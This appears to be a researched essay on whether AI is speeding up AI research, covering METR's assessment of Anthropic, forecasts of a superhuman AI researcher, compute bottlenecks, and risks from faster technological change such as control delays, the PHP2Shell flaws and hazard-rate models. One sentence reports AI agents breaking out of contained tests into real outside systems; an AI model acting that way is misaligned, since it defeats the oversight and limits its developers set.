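The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it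 free use of Claude for the work.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Its reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers which of them depended on missing evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

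The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa notes, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how test difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish for its overall judgement, and would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

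When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included Anthropic's newest internal models. Using only public models, one could still argue that there had been a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

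The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) presents strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The paper links the acceleration to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. These improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, almost a year into METR's baseline period, so part of the 1.9-fold rise may come from comparing reasoning models with a mix of reasoning models and earlier ones.

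METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that it might soon.

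Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that METR found a less certain statement in the private version, where figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

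### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) estimates that speedup at about tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

Cotra's calculation measures progress by effective compute. Training compute has not been growing faster, so better algorithms must account for all the extra progress. If compute and algorithms contributed equally before, algorithmic progress must have become three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it must have become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

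Cotra then assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, so that

rate of discovery ∝ (labour)^½ × (experimental compute)^½.

If experimental compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the increase in discovery, so doubling or tripling discovery takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. A faster pace also uses up the easy improvements sooner and leaves harder ones, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, AI must multiply labour by about ten.

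She means that researchers would do everything ten times faster, as if they had ten days for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of one another's work and spend time coordinating.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute have equal weights. If labour counted for two thirds and compute for one third, the 4- to 9-fold range would fall to about 3 to 5. If the weights were reversed, it would rise to between 8 and 27. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers would require only about a threefold increase in labour, before allowing for harder ideas.

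Other evidence for the size of the speed-up is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

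### Longer tasks and better experiments

Tests show that AI systems are rapidly getting better at doing tasks with checkable answers on their own. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. For METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added some tasks that take people much longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

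Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. Researchers asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Research also requires taste, which means choosing good problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this by giving 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them and reported back, so that the models' programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

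The test measures how much experimental compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. A model that matches the expert with half the compute has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts. The highest multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

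Sherburn found no such break in the models' final scores, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. This can happen when extra experiments improve a score only slowly, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in compute. The multiplier is the right measure if compute for experiments limits research, but it probably overstates how much better the finished research has become.

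TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, and models do worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' judgements 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

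### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led some forecasters to bring their dates forward by more than a year. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes automated within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of that scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%.

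All members of the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the earliest in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, and it called for a pause or slowdown in development.

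The group used several methods, whose dates differ by more than a year. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, and METR's assessment influenced the group more than any other evidence. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.3-fold, most of the revision is no longer justified.

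AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved the middle estimate for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecasters had underestimated progress, but they don't show that the latest dates are right.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but argues that each step takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

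One argument in the essay, published in September 2026, was that nobody could see a runaway acceleration in the data. METR's finding six weeks later weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout the period METR studied, and a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without those additions. AI could also double the pace of research once, as a better programming tool might, even if r were well below 1.

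Naam's second objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. One such estimate put the longest tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That figure works out at about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gap is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

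Part of the gap may exist because real assignments are sometimes vague or impossible, and failing at an impossible task lowers the measured horizon. Anthropic's models may also be ahead of its rivals', but the company has not published comparable data. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that AI can speed up many parts of research long before it can do whole projects reliably.

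### The shortage of compute for experiments

A new idea for training a model is of little use until someone tests it, and tests need chips. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling labour alone has half the effect of doubling both. So if r is 1.2 when both grow together, it is only 0.6 when compute is fixed. Compute may also limit progress more than Cotra's formula allows. If every discovery needs a certain number of large experiments, adding researchers without adding compute eventually stops speeding up progress.

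Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need. If a new method halves the compute needed for each experiment, the same chips can run twice as many. Experimental compute then grows in step with A, and r returns to 1.2. Forethought also argues that months-long training runs can finish sooner when they are more efficient. Choosing experiments better, which TasteVal's multiplier measures, also helps.

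Much depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Companies have often tested ideas on small models, but an idea that works there may fail in the largest ones. If useful experiments must grow along with the leading models, researchers gain little from making an experiment of a fixed size cheaper. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question in 2025 with data from four AI companies. In their main analysis, labour could easily replace compute, but it could hardly do so when they assumed that the relevant experiments grow with the largest models.

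According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic removed the details, along with other evidence. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more with AI. In such cases, labour had been scarcer than compute. But as programming gets faster, a larger share of the remaining time goes to waiting for chips, as Amdahl's law predicts.

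A related objection is that some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could reconstruct to two changes whose benefits increase with compute. If that is still true, a company with a fixed stock of chips would make slower algorithmic progress than past rates suggest, because those rates depended partly on growing compute. Davidson expects the correction to be small. Companies will also keep adding compute for the next few years, so the objection counts less against several years of unusually fast progress than against an explosion driven by software alone.

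### A century in a decade

Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI algorithms more efficient, from the broad ones that most economic work requires. AI's self-improvement loop could quickly advance the narrow capabilities while the broad ones improved slowly.

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect a much wider effect. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that in a decade, AI could bring technological progress that would take people a century without it. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while the effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold. AI's contribution is small at first, but a year after it matches that of all human researchers, it would be about 25 times as large at that rate.

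The equation for ideas shows why they consider a century of progress in a decade plausible. Research effort growing at 4% a year would increase about 50-fold over a century. To make the same discoveries in ten years, the world would need to fit that 50-fold growth into the decade. It would also need ten times as many researchers at each stage, because each stage would last a tenth as long, assuming that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. By the end of the decade, research effort would have to be about 500 times today's. At 25-fold growth a year, AI would go from equalling human researchers to 500 times their effort in about two years. At threefold growth, it would take less than six.

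Lower returns to research would make little difference to this result. If λ were 0.5, so that quadrupling the number of researchers only doubled their output, the required effort would be 5,000 times today's. AI growing 25-fold a year would reach that in under three years.

The argument is weakest in assuming that thinking is the only scarce input. People must build particle accelerators before physicists can use them, and in Hebenstreit and colleagues' hypothetical biomedical project, unavoidable waiting limited the speed-up to 12-fold. Robots and better simulations could remove some delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be uneven, so an average of a century's progress in a decade could combine several centuries' worth of mathematics with only a few decades' worth of medicine.

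In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects on the world will depend mainly on how fast people and institutions change. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful fits this view.

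The electrification of factories is a standard example of such a delay. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the building around the flow of work and retrained their staff. New firms could design their factories around electricity from the start. New firms built around AI could also avoid some of the delay, but they would still have to wait for customers, regulators and clinical trials.

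AI companies face fewer of these obstacles than almost anyone else. The same people build and use the tools, often before outsiders can, and they don't need a regulator's approval to try a new training method. Other organisations are likely to gain less from the same models, at least at first, so a doubling of progress at Anthropic is a poor guide to how much AI has sped up research elsewhere.

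## Why might faster change bring risks nobody has foreseen?

Faster change leaves people less time to notice a danger and respond to it. They can fail to foresee a new invention, the combined effects of several technologies, or the timing of a known danger.

Almost nobody in 1930 expected the atomic bomb. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out how absurd it would have sounded to say that bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Even William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and knew explosives well, said the bomb would never go off.

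In October 2013, a tweet from the Israeli military marking 40 years since the Yom Kippur War unexpectedly made oil prices jump. Sandberg uses the case to show how trading algorithms can react to misread news, because anyone who stops to check it loses the advantage of speed.

The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used encryption methods, but nobody could say when someone would build one.

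### Machines that outrun their controllers

Sandberg argues that time compression opens two gaps. A "cybernetic gap" arises when a machine acts faster than anyone can control it, and an "ethical gap" arises when it acts faster than people can decide what its goals should be.

A simple model from control theory shows why delay matters. Let x be how far a system has drifted from where its operators want it. Left alone, the drift grows at the rate a. The operators push back in proportion to the drift they observed τ seconds ago:

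dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ),

where k is the strength of the correction. If a × τ is less than 1, some value of k will bring the system back under control. If it is more than 1, none will. Weak corrections fail to stop the drift, and strong ones arrive so late that they push the system too far the other way. The delay therefore has to be shorter than about 1.4 times the drift's doubling time. If the drift starts growing ten times as fast, the operators have to react ten times as fast. If both speed up equally, nothing changes.

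The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows both gaps. According to the US market regulators' joint report, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. It had set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

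The contract lost more than 5% of its value in four and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index was briefly down almost 1,000 points. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. Then an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. The circuit breakers for the whole stock market did not trigger because they required a 10% fall, and the Dow fell slightly less. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. Researchers still dispute how much the large sale mattered, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day.

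No person could have stepped in during those minutes as quickly as the five-second pause did. The program's goal also stopped making sense once high volume no longer meant plenty of willing buyers. Sandberg warns that automatic circuit breakers can create a false sense of security because they stop only the events their designers described in advance.

The crash did little lasting damage because prices mostly recovered the same afternoon and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. Speed is more dangerous when nobody can undo the result. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which Sandberg considers just long enough to negotiate by telephone. The flight between Islamabad and Delhi takes about five minutes.

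*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its actual speed. The crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". An equivalent thought experiment keeps technology at its normal pace but has everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

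### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

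That condition has three parts. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries cannot reliably solve global problems that require them all to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

In his best-known example, Bostrom imagines that atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If people could instead have made a bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, even a tiny number of people who wanted to destroy cities could have done so. No government could have kept glass, metal and electricity away from everyone. Before physicists understood nuclear reactions, they had no way to know that bombs would be difficult to build.

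Our survival so far is weak evidence that no future invention will destroy civilisation. If each of 100 major inventions had a 1% chance of doing so, there would still be a 37% chance of surviving them all. Any civilisation that can look back on its record must also have survived, however high the risk was.

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, doubts that invention is random enough for the urn comparison. New technologies develop in steps from existing ones, so he thinks researchers could map the possible inventions, identify the dangerous ones and leave them in the urn. He compares this to car repair, where a good mechanic finds the fault among tens of thousands of parts by knowing what each group of parts does. Bostrom's three conditions concern how people behave once a dangerous invention exists, whereas Ćirković wants to act before it does.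 He offers the mapping as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, though it also weakens the idea that people must draw blindly.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that people can foresee a dangerous technology, but may do so late. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the United States bombed Hiroshima 80 months later. At ten times the pace, governments would have had eight months between the discovery and the bombing. Foreseeing such dangers could also help people who were looking for a weapon.

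Nielsen adds that an invention's danger depends on what else exists. A virus that would devastate one population may not harm an immune one, and long-range missiles would matter less if someone had built an effective missile shield first. In the urn comparison, a ball's colour can therefore depend on the order of the draws. Nielsen expects that people will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that let a small group do catastrophic damage. He presents this as an opinion rather than a detailed argument, and thinks people's views on it depend heavily on the field they trained in.

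### Cheaper access to dangerous tools

A danger can also grow without a new invention, as an existing one gets cheaper. If computing were the only expensive part of a harmful project, and its price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the project's cost would fall a hundredfold in less than 12 years. A small company could then afford a project that only governments could afford before.

Biology has seen similar changes. In 2002, Eckard Wimmer's team announced that it had built a poliovirus from mail-order pieces of DNA, which took about three years. David Evans's team in Canada later did the same with horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox with a genome almost 30 times as long as poliovirus's. That work took about six months and cost roughly $100,000.

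The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons that could kill nearly everyone. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks failed, although its nerve gas killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Nielsen thinks the weapons the cult wanted are probably far easier to develop now.

AI may reduce the expertise needed as well as the cost. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make biological weapons. This does not show that the models do help, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI gave beginners little practical benefit. But companies can measure a model's knowledge much sooner than anyone can test what thousands of people might do with it.

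### Late laws and the Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone trying to control a technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), for example, as refrigerants in the late 1920s because the compounds were neither flammable nor poisonous. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then people around the world used them in refrigerators and spray cans. Still, the dilemma makes control difficult rather than impossible. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, partly because chemical companies could make substitutes.

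Faster change makes the dilemma worse if people adopt a technology sooner but its harms take just as long to appear. If a chemical causes cancer after 20 years, the cancers will still take 20 years to appear, even if a billion people start using it in the first year. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

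Lawmaking adds its own delay. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and the first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators later added them, and the Act came into force in August 2024. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used to train leading models would have increased about 200-fold between the proposal and the Act's entry into force.

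Sandberg calls the result a "policy vacuum", the philosopher James Moor's term for situations in which people have to act but have no policy to follow. Faster parliaments would solve only part of the problem, because nobody can make a sound decision until they have enough information.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language that runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates, provided a recent test of these arguments. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers named the pair PHP2Shell.

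The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to exploit it. Each possible fix had serious drawbacks, such as breaking older software, and the security team could not agree. Work stopped and restarted for months.

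On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. If two teams could find it at about the same time, attackers with similar tools might have found it too. The fix took another 71 days. AI tools helped the team responsible for the fix check reports and group duplicates, but a person made every decision and worked on every patch. Since the start of July, that team had also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Possible flaws had become much easier to find, which gave the few people who could fix them more work.

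Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the secret then leaked, with rumours spreading two days before the planned release. The PHP Foundation said that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that the software firm Chainguard had released the fix early. Attackers could then study the fix before most users were able to install it.

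Some attacks may have started before the fix was released. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the release, but EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) notes that Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked against real systems. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. Those decoys record attempts but cannot run the attack, so they also do not show whether it would have succeeded.

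Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, partly because many run versions that PHP no longer supports. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the first patch was also incomplete and that PHP had to fix it in November, along with other critical flaws.

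The feared wave of attacks did not follow immediately, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported some exploitation. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Administrators may have acted just in time, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared. The case supports the argument about speed gaps, since AI helped reveal the danger much faster than people could remove it. But the longest delay came from a disagreement that began two years earlier, before these AI tools existed.

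### The lattice attack of November 2026

Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions, where certain points are extremely hard to find. Governments have been adopting it because quantum computers did not seem to be much better than ordinary computers at finding those points. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a surprising quantum algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model, that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time.

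For example, a quasi-polynomial method might need n^(log₂ n) steps for a problem of size n, while an exponential one needs 2ⁿ. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps compared with 10³⁰¹. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack does not break the main US standards for lattice cryptography, but expects the attack to improve.

The result was unexpected, but cryptographers had prepared for something like it. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken SIKE, a different candidate for quantum-resistant encryption, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST chose a backup method that does not depend on lattices.

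A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why the date of such a discovery matters. Suppose a secret must stay safe for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and someone will be able to break the old encryption in z years. If x + y is greater than z, an eavesdropper who stores messages now will be able to read some of them while they still need to be secret. If x is 10 and y is 8, for example, the old encryption has to last 18 years. A mathematical discovery can shorten z overnight, but y depends on how quickly banks, governments and manufacturers can replace their systems.

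In 2026, AI agents from several companies also entered real outside computer systems during tests that their developers had meant to keep contained.

### How much of this could people foresee?

The main trends in computing are fairly easy to predict, because price-performance has grown at about the same rate for six decades. Most of the dangers people now discuss are also old concerns. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann worried about nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate, and argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote about how to control an ultraintelligent machine.

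A warning is much less useful than a forecast. Von Neumann thought energy might be free within a few decades, and Nielsen quotes his remark that most "first guesses" about such changes are wrong. People tend to remember old warnings that came true and forget the others.

Faster analysis also improves defence. In Japan, sensors detect the first signs of an earthquake and stop trains before the strong shaking reaches them. In the control model, the sensors make τ short enough for the response to work. Sandberg adds that a fast enough controller can stabilise a system that was previously impossible to control. AI audits gave PHP's developers ten weeks to work on a fix that they might otherwise have started only after an attack. Speed can therefore make people safer in some ways, but these examples do not show whether the gains in defence outweigh the new dangers.

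Even so, nobody can predict from steady growth in compute when a particular danger will arrive, because nobody knows exactly how much compute it requires. Suppose that estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 1,000. If the available compute grows by 49% a year, the possible dates cover about 17 years. If it grows fivefold a year, they cover just over four. Faster growth narrows the range of dates but leaves less time to prepare. The EU, for example, needed more than three years to pass its AI Act. Recent evidence is strongest for surprises about timing, which include the PHP and lattice cases and forecasters' repeated underestimates of the pace of AI.

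Unforeseen interactions are also likely to continue, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of technologies. A hundred technologies form 4,950 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Most pairs are harmless, but nobody can test them all. Interactions can cause harm even when each program follows its instructions, as happened in the flash crash.

The evidence is weakest for the risk of a catastrophic invention that nobody has imagined. Even the atomic bomb, the standard example, had appeared in fiction three decades before anyone built one. But a list of known dangers cannot include one that nobody has imagined, so the lack of a convincing example does little to rule out such an invention.

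## Does faster progress raise or lower the total risk?

Faster progress brings new dangers sooner, but it can also shorten the time people spend exposed to them. To compare the two effects, researchers add up the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per year if none has happened yet. If the hazard over a whole period adds up to H, then

chance of survival = e^(−H).

A hazard of 1% a year for 50 years gives an H of 0.5 and a 61% chance of survival.

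The effect of speed depends on the kind of danger. State risk, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war since 1945, accumulates as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk, also called step risk, comes once, when people introduce something new. For example, before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

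### More people with dangerous tools

The draft paper *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe in the World with Exponentially Growing Technologies* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) models how risk grows as dangerous tools get cheaper. Suppose n people or groups each have a probability p of causing a global catastrophe in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in t years is (1 − p)^(nt). With 100 such actors and a p of 0.00001, the risk is about 10% over a century and takes 3,000 years to reach 95%.

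The result changes if n grows exponentially, as it might if DNA-editing equipment keeps getting cheaper. In the draft's main example, the risk rises from about 1% to 99% within ten years. Shovelain and Turchin called this a "dangerous decade" and thought it could start as early as the 2020s.

The calculation contains two mistakes. First, it multiplies the final number of actors by the whole elapsed time, as if everyone active in year 20 had been active from the start. The draft also gives the correct formula, which multiplies the survival chances of successive years, but someone has asked in a note beside it why this is necessary. Second, the number of actors grows as e^(0.5t), which doubles every 1.4 years, not every two years as stated.

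With one actor at the start, the same p and a true two-year doubling, the cumulative risk after T years is

1 − e^(−p × (2/ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1)).

This gives a risk of about 3% after 20 years, compared with 99% under the draft's formula. The risk reaches 61% after 30 years and 98% after 34. There is still a dangerous decade, but it comes later, with the risk climbing from 6% to 85% between years 22 and 32.

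The timing of the rise depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting values. If each actor were ten times less dangerous, the same rise would come less than seven years later. If the number of actors doubled every ten years, the risk would take about 127 years to reach 61%.

The conclusion assumes that nobody gets better at defence. If vaccines, monitoring and security halve p every two years, they exactly cancel the growth in the number of actors, and the risk after 30 years is only 0.03%. If p halves every three years, the risk still accelerates, but it takes about 80 years to reach 61%. If p halves every 18 months, the total risk stays below 0.01% forever. Shovelain and Turchin compare their curve to the spread of computer viruses in the 1980s, but computing survived those viruses because people also built defences. They also suggest that a smaller catastrophe might halt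 technological progress before a larger one becomes possible.

Testing the model requires knowing how quickly the number of capable actors is growing and how often their attempts succeed. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people. That is too few attacks to estimate a doubling time. Leigh thinks a lack of capability has held attackers back, and that AI and cheaper biology may be weakening this limit.

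### Less time in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard is then

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Dividing by dA/dt, the speed of progress, gives the time spent at each level. If the world needs 50 years to get through a period with a 1% annual hazard, it has a 61% chance of surviving. At twice the speed, it needs 25 years and has a 78% chance. Faster progress may look more dangerous at the time because the riskiest technologies arrive sooner, but the world also gets past them sooner.

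This works only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. Stopping progress would not prevent it either, because a constant hazard of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of surviving a century and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving a millennium. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in disaster.

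A permanent acceleration can even make survival possible where it was not before. Suppose the yearly hazard is 1% divided by the level of technology. If that level rises each year through 1, 2, 3, 4, the hazards are 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the level instead rises through 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the hazards never add up to more than about 1.6%.

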